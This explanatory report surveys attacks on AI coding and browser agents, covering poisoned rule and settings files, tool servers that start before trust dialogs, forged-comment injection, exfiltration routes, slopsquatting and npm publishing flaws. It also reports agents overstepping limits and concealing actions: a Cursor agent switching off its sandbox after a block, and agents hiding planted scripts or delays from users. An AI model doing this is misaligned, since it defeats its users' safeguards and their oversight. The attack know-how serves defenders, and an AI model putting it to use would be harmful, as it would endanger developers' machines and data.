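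For a company, the same clustering means that if an attacker poisons a repository all of its developers use, many of them may run the planted code on the same day. A risk estimate that treats each developer's risk as independent would miss this possibility.

Nobody has measured q. The closest evidence comes from Nakibly and Babo, who also searched the READMEs of GitHub's two million most-starred repositories for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found attacks in four repositories, but only two were distinct, and the others were copies in renamed repositories. One attack told language models to buy a cryptocurrency token, and the other told coding agents to perform a long sequence of downloads and training runs without asking the user for confirmation.

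The figure of four in two million counts repositories instead of tasks, so it does not estimate q. A search for hidden text would also have missed all planted code, as well as the 0DIN and AI Now demonstrations, whose instructions were in plain view. Attacks that plant code do occur on a large scale. The AI Now Institute cites the Megalodon campaign of May 2026, which poisoned more than 5,500 GitHub repositories.

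The value of q also varies greatly. It is presumably tiny for a well-maintained project that a developer has used for years, but it is 1 for a coding exercise from a fake recruiter. In that case, by CIPR's figures, a single request to run the tests would carry a 45.5% risk.

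## Instruction and settings files that agents trust

A developer who downloads a project may also download instruction and settings files for their coding agent. Teams keep these files in the repository so that everyone on the project gets the same rules and tools. A README reaches the model only if the agent opens it, but the harness loads instruction files as standing guidance and applies settings files itself, sometimes before the user has typed anything. Anyone who can get a change into the repository can therefore alter how other people's agents work.

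### What each kind of file can do

The security firm Mindgard describes several kinds of project file that affect an agent in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*. Four matter most here:

| Kind | What it does | Does an attack need the model to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or a Cursor rule file | Adds text to the model's context as guidance | Yes |
| Permission list | Lets the agent make certain tool calls without asking the user | Yes |
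| Hook | Makes the harness run a command at a set moment, such as the start of a session | No |
| Tool-server declaration | Gives the harness a command that starts an MCP server | No |

A model can refuse a malicious instruction, and a permission list takes effect only when the model makes a call that the list covers. But the harness starts hooks and tool servers without input from the model, so a more careful model doesn't protect against malicious ones. A malicious server can copy a developer's keys as soon as it starts, even if the model never uses its tools.

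*GitInject* (2026) demonstrates that an automated reviewer may load an instruction file from an unmerged pull request, so the attacker's change doesn't always have to be accepted before it affects the agent.

### Hidden text in rule files

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes an attack that the security firm Pillar Security calls the Rules File Backdoor. The attacker uses invisible Unicode characters to hide instructions in a rule file. A person who opens the file sees ordinary coding advice, but the model also receives the hidden instructions.

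In the demonstration, published in March 2025, the user asked Cursor for a simple web page. Cursor produced one that loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled. The hidden text described this script as a security requirement and instructed the agent not to mention it, and Cursor's reply did not mention the script. A developer could still have found it by reading the page's code. Karliner does not report how often the attack worked.

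A poisoned rule file can affect every later session in the project, and people who copy the repository copy the file too. Developers also share rule files in public collections, which gives an attacker a way into unrelated projects.

Cursor replied that the risk was the users' responsibility, and maintained this after Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration. GitHub replied that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions, but on 1 May 2025 it added a warning on its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text (GitHub, 2025). The warning helps people who view a file there before downloading it, but it does not flag visible instructions in a long file that nobody reads.

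### How often agents followed poisoned rules

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions in plain view on a larger scale. Its system, AIShellJack, contains 314 malicious instructions based on 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For each test, the system added one instruction to a rule file from a popular collection and opened a real project in Cursor or GitHub Copilot. It then prompted the agent to reorganise the code according to the rules, and recorded the commands the agent ran. Both editors could run commands without approval.

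When Cursor chose the model itself, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across five projects. On one of these projects, Claude 4 Sonnet ran the malicious commands in 69.1% of tests in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ran them in about 75% in Cursor and 41.1% in Copilot. The harness made a large difference, as it did in CIPR.

These rates cover actions of very different severity. Of the 314 instructions, 56 told the agent to explore the machine, for example by listing its environment variables, and these succeeded 91.1% of the time. Instructions to send data out succeeded 55.6% of the time, but there were only nine of them. The researchers counted an attack as successful even if the agent carried out only part of it, though in a sample they checked by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks had run to completion.

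The attacker's wording mattered far more than the user's. In a smaller test with 20 instructions, changing the user's request kept the number of successes between 15 and 19. The standard attack, which succeeded 15 times, had a heading that marked the command as a mandatory first step and a claim that it was for debugging. Removing the debugging claim raised the number of successes to 17, but removing the heading reduced it to zero. A measured success rate therefore depends heavily on the phrasing the researchers choose.

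Blocking the agent's access to the terminal would not have solved the problem. When Liu and colleagues changed the attack to target the project's source code, the agent inserted the harmful command there in 277 of 314 tests. The command would then run whenever the developer started the program.

The 84% figure describes agents from around May 2025, when Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were leading models. The researchers revised the paper in April 2026, and a follow-up article, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), calls the problem a fundamental architectural flaw. But both report results from the 2025 models, so they can't show how often current agents would follow the same rule files. The AI Now Institute's more recent attack also worked through instruction files, which suggests that the problem persists.

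### Agents that change the editor's settings

An attacker who can get an agent to write a harmful settings file does not have to put one in the repository. In December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk disclosed more than 30 flaws, known together as IDEsaster, in code editors with AI features and their extensions. According to The Hacker News (2025), 24 of them had identifiers in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. Marzouk found attacks that worked on every AI editor tested.

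One of the attacks works as follows:

1. The agent reads text that contains an injected instruction, perhaps in a file or a page that the user has asked it to consult.
2. It edits the project's editor settings, which include the location of the program that checks PHP code. The new location is that of an attacker's program.
3. The editor tries to check some PHP code and runs the attacker's program instead.

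The setting had existed for years and was reasonably safe while only developers changed it. Marzouk argues that the makers of AI editors left older features like this one out of their threat models.

Another IDEsaster attack steals data without running a program. The agent reads a sensitive file, then creates a data file that refers to a format definition on the attacker's server. When the editor automatically requests that definition, the request carries the stolen data.

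The attack on the PHP setting works only if the agent can write files without approval. Many users would have allowed this without knowing it, because the editors approved changes to files inside the project by default. Anthropic responded to the Claude Code versions of these attacks with a security warning. Marzouk advises users to use such tools only with projects and files they trust.

### Code that ran before the user agreed

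When users first open a folder, harnesses commonly ask whether they trust it. This dialog can protect users only if nothing harmful in the folder takes effect before they answer. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, reported three flaws in how Claude Code handled project settings, two of which took effect before the user answered. Their employer, the security firm Check Point, published the findings in February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed all three flaws.

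| Flaw | What a malicious project could do | Reported | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | Run a command once the user trusted the folder, with no further prompt | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025: a clearer warning |
| Self-approved tool servers (CVE-2025-59536) | Run a command before the user answered the dialog | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025: servers wait for the user's approval |
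| Redirected requests (CVE-2026-21852) | Obtain the user's Anthropic API key before the user answered | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025: no requests until the user accepts the dialog |

The flaw with tool servers came from a convenience for teams. Claude Code normally asked before it started a project's MCP servers, but a setting in the project's own repository could approve them in advance. In Check Point's test, a harmless program standing in for an attack opened before the user had answered the trust dialog.

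The redirection flaw let project settings change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests, so an attack needed no malicious program. When a user opened the project folder, Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the dialog. Each one contained the user's API key, the credential for Anthropic's models. An attacker who received the key could run up charges and reach files that the user's colleagues had stored in the same workspace. Anthropic blocked direct downloads of uploaded files, but Donenfeld and Vanunu asked Claude to make a copy, which they could download.

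Codex had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-61260. According to The Hacker News, Codex started up and ran the tool-server commands in a project's settings without asking the user.

### What a user agrees to by trusting a folder

These fixes did not settle what should happen after the user accepts the dialog. In May 2026, Adversa AI's *TrustFall* showed that a malicious project could still run a program on the developer's machine after the developer pressed Enter once. The project declares a tool server and contains the setting that approves it. Once the user trusts the folder, the harness starts the server outside any sandbox, with all the user's permissions.

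The security firm found the same behaviour in four command-line agents. All four preselected the option to trust the folder, but their dialogs gave users different amounts of information:

| Agent | Does the dialog mention tool servers? | Does it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's folder-trust dialog warned users that a project's tool servers could execute code and let them trust the folder with those servers switched off. In the version that Adversa AI tested, the dialog asked only, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?"

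Anthropic declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability, arguing that a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's whole configuration, so code that runs afterwards has not crossed a security boundary. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argues that users can't give informed consent to something the dialog does not mention. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis* makes a similar point and compares the dialog to browser warnings that almost everyone clicks through.

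Adversa AI's best evidence is an inconsistency in Claude Code. If a project's settings try to switch off permission prompts for the agent's built-in tools, Claude Code shows a separate red warning with the exit option preselected. A project that approves its own tool servers triggers no such warning, even though a server can run any program without waiting for the model to act. Anthropic replied that the two settings concern different surfaces and that the extra warning is an additional layer of defence, but this does not explain why users need that layer less for tool servers.

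By November 2026, Anthropic's documentation described a separate approval prompt for a project's tool servers. Anthropic also states that if a repository approves its own servers, Claude Code ignores that approval in a folder the user has not trusted. This rule does not cover trusted folders, so a project may still be able to skip the separate prompt once the user accepts the trust dialog.

Agents may also trust a folder for longer than users expect. In February 2026, Mindgard reported that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI continued to trust a folder after its settings had changed. A developer might approve a harmless project and download a colleague's update months later. If an attacker has used the colleague's account to change a tool-server command, the new command runs the next time the developer starts the agent.

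All three companies closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that trust in a workspace covers whatever it later contains, and that users should rely on ordinary code review. OpenAI added that repeated prompts could lead people to approve them without reading. Google called the behaviour intended.

Mindgard answers that reviewers can easily miss a one-word change to a settings file among dozens of other changes. It proposes that the harness store a digital fingerprint of the settings when the user approves them. If the fingerprint later differs, the harness would show the changes and ask again. Mindgard expects this to add few prompts, because these settings seldom change once a project is running. Cursor fixed a comparable flaw in 13 days in 2025, and Visual Studio Code already asks for confirmation when a tool server's configuration changes.

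The companies have a reasonable point, since a colleague's compromised account could also plant code in the project's tests, and a new prompt about settings would not stop that. But harmful tests do nothing until somebody runs them, whereas a harmful tool server can start as soon as the developer opens the agent, before they can check what changed. The prompt would close that route with little inconvenience.

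### How common risky settings are

A settings file can be dangerous even when its author meant no harm. It may name the package that provides a tool server without pinning the version. If an attacker takes over that package, the unchanged file now points to malicious code.

In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) searched 2,660 public GitHub repositories for such settings. Each repository contained at least two kinds of agent configuration.

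| Setting | Repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server without a pinned version | 260 | 9.8% |
| Skill that grants itself broad use of tools | 101 | 3.8% |
| Permission list that allows a broad range of commands | 67 | 2.5% |
| At least one of these | 409 | 15.4% |

Only 1,063 of the repositories configured tool servers, and 24.5% of those had at least one unpinned server. Pinning the server's own package removes only part of the risk, since the poisoned LiteLLM package arrived through an MCP server's indirect dependencies.

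The study counted the settings declared in the files. It did not test whether any harness loaded them, whether a sandbox limited them, or whether an attacker exploited them. Some broad permissions may also be deliberate. An exploratory search for configurations that might send credentials over the network flagged six repositories, but the researchers confirmed none of them.

The percentages also don't describe GitHub as a whole, because Kapner and colleagues found repositories partly through public lists and plugin marketplaces, which favour people who advertise their agent tools. They also excluded 1,633 candidate repositories that had only instruction files.

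A scanner can miscount problems if it misinterprets a permission rule. Some projects let the agent use `find`, the file-search command, without asking the user. `find` has an option that runs other programs, but Claude Code's documentation states that a general permission for `find` does not cover that option. The scanner treated the permission as allowing the agent to run almost anything. The team had built the same misunderstanding into a second program written to check the scanner, so the two programs agreed on every one of the resulting false findings. Correcting the error removed 62 findings and took 15 repositories off the preliminary list of those with a problem.

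## Web pages, browsers and network access

An agent with web access can come across an attacker's text while working on a project the attacker has never touched, whereas text planted in a repository affects only agents that work in that repository. Web access also lets the agent send the developer's data to outsiders.

### Acting on an answer found online

Suppose the build of the bank's app fails and the developer asks an agent to fix it. The agent might proceed as follows:

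1. It searches the web for the error message, and the titles and extracts of the results enter its context.
2. It fetches a promising page, such as a documentation page or a forum thread. The harness typically converts the page to plain text, which may include text that a person looking at the page would not see.
3. One answer blames an outdated configuration and gives a command that supposedly repairs it.
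4. The agent requests that command, and the harness runs it or asks the developer for approval.

A coding agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds on web pages, because documentation consists largely of commands for the reader to run. It therefore has to judge whether a command does what the page claims and whether the author can be trusted.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can deceive an agent even when a developer has told it to apply only fixes from a project's maintainers. When an agent reads a discussion on GitHub, it receives each comment with the author's name and role. The attacker posts a comment that imitates this format, so the agent reads one comment as two, takes the second for a maintainer's, and runs the attacker's command.

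The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, even though all three generally refused commands from untrusted commenters. By default, they also asked the user before running a command, but the reasoning they displayed repeated the false claim that a maintainer had recommended the fix, so the user had little reason to object.

The forged comment gives the agent false information about who wrote what, rather than telling it to abandon its task, and most defences don't look for this. In one set of tests, ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against advanced defences, while forged data succeeded up to 50% of the time. The forgery doesn't have to be exact. GitHub's tools can mark a commenter's quotation marks as ordinary text, and a conventional program would then read them correctly, but the models often still treated them as the start of a new comment.

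Injections are present on live websites. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 32,187 pages with injections that a commercial browser agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. These pages came from a set that automatic filters had flagged as suspicious, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common injections are across the whole web.

### Four ways for data to leave

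An agent can send data out without an obvious upload, because almost any network request contains something that the sender chose.

| Route | How the data travels | Where the attacker collects it |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | The agent requests a page on the attacker's site and includes the data in the address | The web server's log of requested addresses |
| Name lookup | A program looks up an invented name that contains the data and ends in the attacker's domain | The server that answers lookups for that domain |
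| Image request | The agent writes a reply containing an image whose address includes the data, and the program displaying the reply fetches the image | The web server's log |
| Post to a permitted service | The agent uploads a file, posts a comment or shares a document on a site it may use | The attacker's account on that site |

Data theft through an AI agent's browser can look like ordinary browsing. *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, by the security firm Zenity, describes how Perplexity's Comet browser read local files and sent them out as a normal page load. The security firm Tenable found that an attacker could extract a user's saved information and location through Google Gemini's browsing tool. Researchers at the University of Washington describe a hidden instruction for an agent to enter its summary of a page into a form, which the page then submits automatically.

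Name lookups are easy to overlook because they happen before any connection to the site. A lookup can carry data out even if a firewall then blocks the connection. The 0DIN demonstration instead used a lookup to bring a command in.

Companies can restrict an agent to a list of allowed domains. This blocks requests to the attacker's own website, and also DNS lookups of the attacker's domain if the system refuses to resolve names that are not on the list. But a coding agent usually needs GitHub, where attackers can open accounts. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tested an attack that adds a second destination to a project's Git settings and uploads the repository there. If that destination is also on GitHub, the list does not block the upload, because the company's repositories and the attacker's share a domain.

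Google Drive presents the same problem. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, Zenity got Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, to share every file in a user's Drive with an attacker's account, without the files having to leave Google's service.

A broad entry on a list of trusted sites also covers any vulnerable site under that domain. TechRadar's *Experts warn Claude Chrome extension could let hackers hijack online browsing* reports that Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome trusted every site under claude.ai. One of those sites had a flaw that let attackers run their own code on it and send commands to the extension. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.41.

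### Fetching a page and using a logged-in browser

When a harness simply fetches a web page, the request normally doesn't include the developer's cookies, the small pieces of data that sites use to recognise a logged-in user. The harness therefore receives what a logged-out visitor would. The page can still mislead the agent, but fetching it doesn't by itself give the agent access to the developer's accounts.

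An agent that drives the developer's own browser can act on sites where the developer is already logged in. Claude in Chrome works with the user's existing logins, and AI Central's *Open Sesame!* reports that OpenAI released a Chrome extension for Codex in May 2026 that lets the agent work across several tabs of the developer's live browser. Such an agent can change a repository's settings or delete a cloud server by clicking the same buttons as the developer. It doesn't need to read a password or a key, so moving credentials out of files on the laptop doesn't prevent these actions.

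Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops code on one site from reading the user's data on another. But a browser agent reads and acts across all the tabs, so a comment on a social network can lead it to do something in the user's email account. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) compares the resulting attacks to ones that the web security community spent years learning to stop.

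Zenity demonstrated several attacks on accounts that developers use:

| Account or tool | Browser agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | ChatGPT Atlas | Added the attacker to a private repository |
| Amazon Web Services | Gemini in Chrome | Deleted live servers |
| Gmail | Claude in Chrome | Sent the contents of the inbox to the attacker |
| A Jupyter notebook, a programming tool running on the user's machine | Gemini in Chrome | Gave the attacker a reverse shell |

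In the attacks on GitHub and Amazon, a web page first planted false entries in the browser's history, which the agent later treated as facts about the user. An agent with access to email can also get past a second login step. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that the Claude extension got into protected accounts by waiting for one-time codes to arrive in the inbox.

Zenity sells security products for AI agents, and these demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but not how often they work. According to SC Media, Google fixed every flaw Zenity reported, while the other companies left some unfixed, and OpenAI was already retiring Atlas. Perplexity blocked Comet's access to local files, but Zenity got around the block twice.

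Asking the user before each click helps only if the question is informative. Choi and colleagues planted a fake button in a product review and gave it the same ID number as the page's real "Buy Now" button. Claude in Chrome tried to click the fake button to read more reviews, but the click would have bought the product. It asked for confirmation without specifying which button. The same attack failed on Atlas, which gave page elements random IDs that the attacker could not predict.

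### A flaw in Cursor's built-in browser

Many coding tools now have a built-in browser where the agent can preview a web app, read documentation or test an interface. In October 2026, the security firm Forever Security disclosed flaws in five of these browsers. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes an attack on Cursor that needed only a web page and one press of the Enter key.

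The page showed the developer a harmless-looking button labelled "Start setup", with a command for the agent hidden behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer approved. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. In the test, the command only opened a calculator, but an attacker could have run any program with the developer's permissions.

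Forever Security reported the flaw on 10 September, and Cursor fixed it on 1 October. The attack did not always work, and its success depended on the model. KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026) notes that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so its report is also advertising, but says the report documents the technical details clearly.

In Codex and VS Code, a malicious project could contain a local web page that opened when the user clicked a link from the assistant. The page could then read files anywhere on the disk and send out SSH keys and npm tokens. Neither product had a fix as of 29 October. Anthropic has fixed a similar flaw in the preview pane of Claude Code Desktop, though Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* reports that researchers got around the first fix before a more complete one was released. A better model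 would not have stopped these pages from stealing files, because the browser ran their code itself.

### How often injections work on browser agents

In August 2025, Anthropic tested its browser agent with 123 attacks in 29 scenarios. Without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. Newer models did so well on Anthropic's early tests that the company switched to stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who are hired to test systems by attacking them.

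Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that in the newer test, 17.6% of attacks that reached the model succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5, both without additional safeguards. Anthropic then added probes that scan incoming content for injections, and a classifier that compares each action with the user's request. With both in place, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

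Chen and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker can keep revising the injection. They gave seven models the same 1,024 web tasks and began each attack with an injection in its original wording, usually one found on a live site. If it failed, other models used the agent's response to rewrite the injection, for up to 64 attempts per task. An automatic check of the agent's answer and the test system's state determined whether the attack had worked.

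| Model | Original injection | After revision | Revised attacks that only had to change the answer | Revised attacks that had to change something in the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
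| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Resistance to the original injections was a poor guide to which models were safest. Kimi K2 resisted them better than Sonnet 5 did, but was the most vulnerable of the seven models once the attacker could revise them.

Sonnet 5's 30.7% is consistent with Anthropic's result of zero. Chen and colleagues tested the model without Anthropic's probes and classifier, tailored each attack to it, and counted attacks as successful even if they changed only its answer. For harm such as deleting a server, the 7.9% figure is more relevant. A false answer can still hurt a developer, for instance if the agent reports that a malicious package is safe.

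The study also found that models can recognise an injection and still follow it. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page as an attack when asked separately. Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern with Bagmar and Saraf's malicious package.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) notes that some recent Gemini and Claude models fall for fewer than 1% of older attacks carried over from a large public contest. But the study's own strongest automated attackers still succeeded against the most robust models.

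### From browsing to coding

Results from browser agents are a poor guide to how often a coding agent will follow an injection. None of Saban's 140 handwritten attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 in multi-step browser tasks. In coding tasks, his best attack through a malicious skill file succeeded in all 40 runs on Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4. He concludes that safety training has concentrated on browsers, where researchers have done most of their testing.

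That explanation is plausible, but the two cases differ in more than the type of work. An agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill file, whereas it reads a web page for information about a task. Some of the difference may therefore come from how much authority the text has.

By contrast, VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the agent used a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The outcome depends on what the agent reads and what it can do afterwards, so neither setting is inherently safer.

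The lesson about persistent attackers probably carries over to coding agents, since TrojanForge also succeeded far more often when it could revise its attacks. But malicious instructions are harder to spot in coding than in most browser tests. Unlike an order to forward someone's email in a product review, a command in a forum answer doesn't look out of place, because the agent went there to find one. To measure that risk, researchers would need to plant false answers to real error messages and count how often coding agents run the commands.

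## Packages that agents choose and install

Many of the commands that coding agents find in documentation and forum answers install packages. Agents also install packages unprompted when a task seems to need them. In both cases, a stranger's code can start running on the developer's machine within seconds.

### From a suggestion to running code

Suppose the developer at the bank asks an agent to let customers export their statements as spreadsheets. The agent needs a package that writes spreadsheet files, and the installation goes as follows:

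1. The agent chooses a name from memory, a web search or the project's files. A developer working by hand made this choice, perhaps after comparing a few packages and their maintainers.
2. The package manager picks a version, normally the newest one that the project's rules allow. A developer could ask for a different version.
3. The package manager downloads the package and its dependencies. Hardly anyone checked these one by one, even before agents.
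4. Any installation scripts run. A developer could still cancel before this point, unless the agent runs commands without approval.
5. The app loads the package, and the rest of its code runs.

Bagmar and Saraf found that agents detect wrong package names much more reliably than bad versions or sources. Agents avoided obvious misspellings in almost every run, but Cursor installed plausible variants, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core`, in 28 of 30 runs.

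When a project specified a version with a published security flaw, all nine combinations of harness and model installed it every time. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code mentioned the flaw in 28 of 30 runs, but only after installing the package. In a separate test with one vulnerable package, Sonnet 4.6 refused to install it in two of ten runs, and in all ten once the researchers told it to check versions for known flaws. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* found that, in the pull requests it examined, a patched version was available in about 87% of the cases where agents chose a vulnerable one.

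A second package source adds another risk, because Python's package manager, pip, compares the versions in every source and installs the highest version. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, a project needed an internal package from a company server. The same server offered a malicious copy of the testing tool pytest, labeled version 99.0.0. Agents in Claude Code and Copilot CLI avoided the copy in every run, while those in Codex and Cursor installed it in 35 of 40 runs.

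The security firm Bloom Security estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. But *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) also gives Bloom's figure for developer machines as two to three a day, or only 60 to 90 a month. Lasting additions to a project are much rarer. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests by agents added a dependency. Many installations probably set up packages that a project already uses.

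### Package names that models invent

A language model sometimes recommends a package that does not exist, and the installation normally fails. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers the invented name and waits for people or agents to install it. The term combines "AI slop" with typosquatting, the older practice of registering misspelled names.

In 2023, the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models recommended a Python package called `huggingface-cli`. A real command has this name, but the package that provides it is called something else. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Mirrors and security scanners also download packages, so this figure doesn't measure how many developers were deceived. But the name also appeared in the README of an Alibaba research project. daily.dev reported that, in a later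 test, a researcher registered an invented npm package name and found downloads from 237 repositories.

The newest measurement comes from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). In April 2026, Churilov gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented names, at 3.6% of package mentions, and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest, at 5.0%. The 2024 study that supplied the questions had found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Commercial models have improved little since then, while the one open model in the new test, from DeepSeek, had a similar rate to theirs, at 4.8%.

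All five models invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Attackers can't register some of these names because the registries block them. PyPI's security team and the security firm Socket reviewed an earlier version of the list and found 41 PyPI names and 12 npm names that an outsider could register.

About six months later, 25 of the 2,282 names the models had invented had been registered. At least one of these packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes reserve such names to protect people. The malicious registration does not show that the attacker got the name from a model or that an agent installed the package. As of July 2026, nobody had publicly reported a real attack that used slopsquatting.

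Churilov did not test agents that could search the web or query a registry, and no published comparison seems to show how much these tools reduce the problem. Bagmar and Saraf gave seven models a project that used the Python package Celery but did not list it in the documentation, and all seven worked out the correct name in every run. This result is encouraging, but Celery is well known, and its package has the same name as the module that programs import.

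A registry lookup can catch a package name that a model invented only while nobody has registered it. Once an attacker registers the name, the lookup finds the attacker's package. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a system that also examines a package's metadata. If a name looks invented, the system prompts the model again, and after several failures it sends the request to another model.

Attackers may also try to make agents choose the wrong package. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) considers skills whose innocent-looking text makes agents invent more package names. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) considers rule files that make an agent replace a particular package with the attacker's.

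### PromptMink

An attacker can also make a package look like a good choice to an agent. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm ReversingLabs calls PromptMink. The firm attributes it to the North Korean group Famous Chollima, based on the campaign's targets and server setup.

The attackers published bait packages with working cryptocurrency functions and READMEs that praised them at length. The bait contained no malicious code but depended on a second package that did. When npm removed one of these dependencies on 7 October 2025, the attackers released the same code under another name that day and changed the bait to use it, which let the bait packages keep building a reputation. The malware stole files that might contain passwords and keys, and later versions also copied whole projects and gave the attackers remote access through SSH.

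At least one project, the cryptocurrency trading program openpaw-graveyard, added one of the bait packages on 28 February 2026. The project's history lists Claude Opus as co-author of the change. ReversingLabs reports that the program ran the malicious code, but does not identify any stolen money. In January, a bot on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had described using the same package to create a cryptocurrency.

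The co-author label doesn't show whether Claude found the package or the developer asked for it. Pezo infers from the number of packages and the style of their READMEs that agents were the intended targets. The report also claims that the packages fooled agents more often than they fooled people, but gives no figures. Attackers can, however, test a README on the model their victims use, as they can with poisoned repositories.

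### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security described an attack in which an AGENTS.md file instructed a coding agent to install a malicious npm package called `function-color`. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the firm's software stopped the agent from installing the package on a customer's computer. The file was in the Downloads folder, written for Codex and disguised as engineering guidelines.

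The attempt was blocked, and nobody knows how the file reached the computer. The researchers showed that a web page could have put it there, because a website can save a file to Downloads without a click.

In laboratory tests, Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. Most used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, on an isolated virtual machine. The instruction file's length and dull tone helped the attack succeed, since Codex refused a short request to install the package. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) explains that Codex first added the attacker's tool server to its own settings. Those settings applied to the whole computer, so the server also started in later sessions in other folders.

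The attack works only if the user has trusted the Downloads folder and starts Codex there. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads.

A package can also plant an instruction file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious library detected Codex and wrote an AGENTS.md file. The file instructed Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and not mention it in the pull request summary. OpenAI replied that this did not significantly increase the risk from a compromised dependency. The library could already run code, but the delay would remain in the project's source code after someone removed the library.

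### The right name and a valid publisher

An agent can choose a reputable package, spell its name correctly and still install an attacker's version. One defence against this is Trusted Publishing, which npm has offered since July 2025. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow file (a set of build instructions) may publish a package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token, and npm exchanges it for a publishing credential that expires within minutes. The maintainer no longer has to store a long-lasting credential that a thief could use.

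Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes a flaw that Bloom Security found in this system. npm identified the repository only by its name. If the maintainer renamed or deleted it, an attacker could create a new repository under the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename, and publish new versions of the package. npm did not check the permanent ID numbers in GitHub's token, which would have revealed the switch.

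Bloom demonstrated the attack on its own package and counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together have over a million monthly downloads. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw. Adebayo reports that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing an affected package, but "affected" means only that an attacker could have taken the package over.

GitHub received the report on 6 June and announced a fix on 2 October. A configuration's first successful release now ties it to the repository's permanent identity, and configurations that have not published anything expire after 48 hours. GitHub has not clarified whether older configurations received the same protection automatically.

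Users can also check a release's provenance, a signed record of the repository and build that produced it. In Bloom's attack, this record names the attacker's repository. But that repository has the maintainer's old name, so a user who doesn't know the project moved could easily miss the difference.

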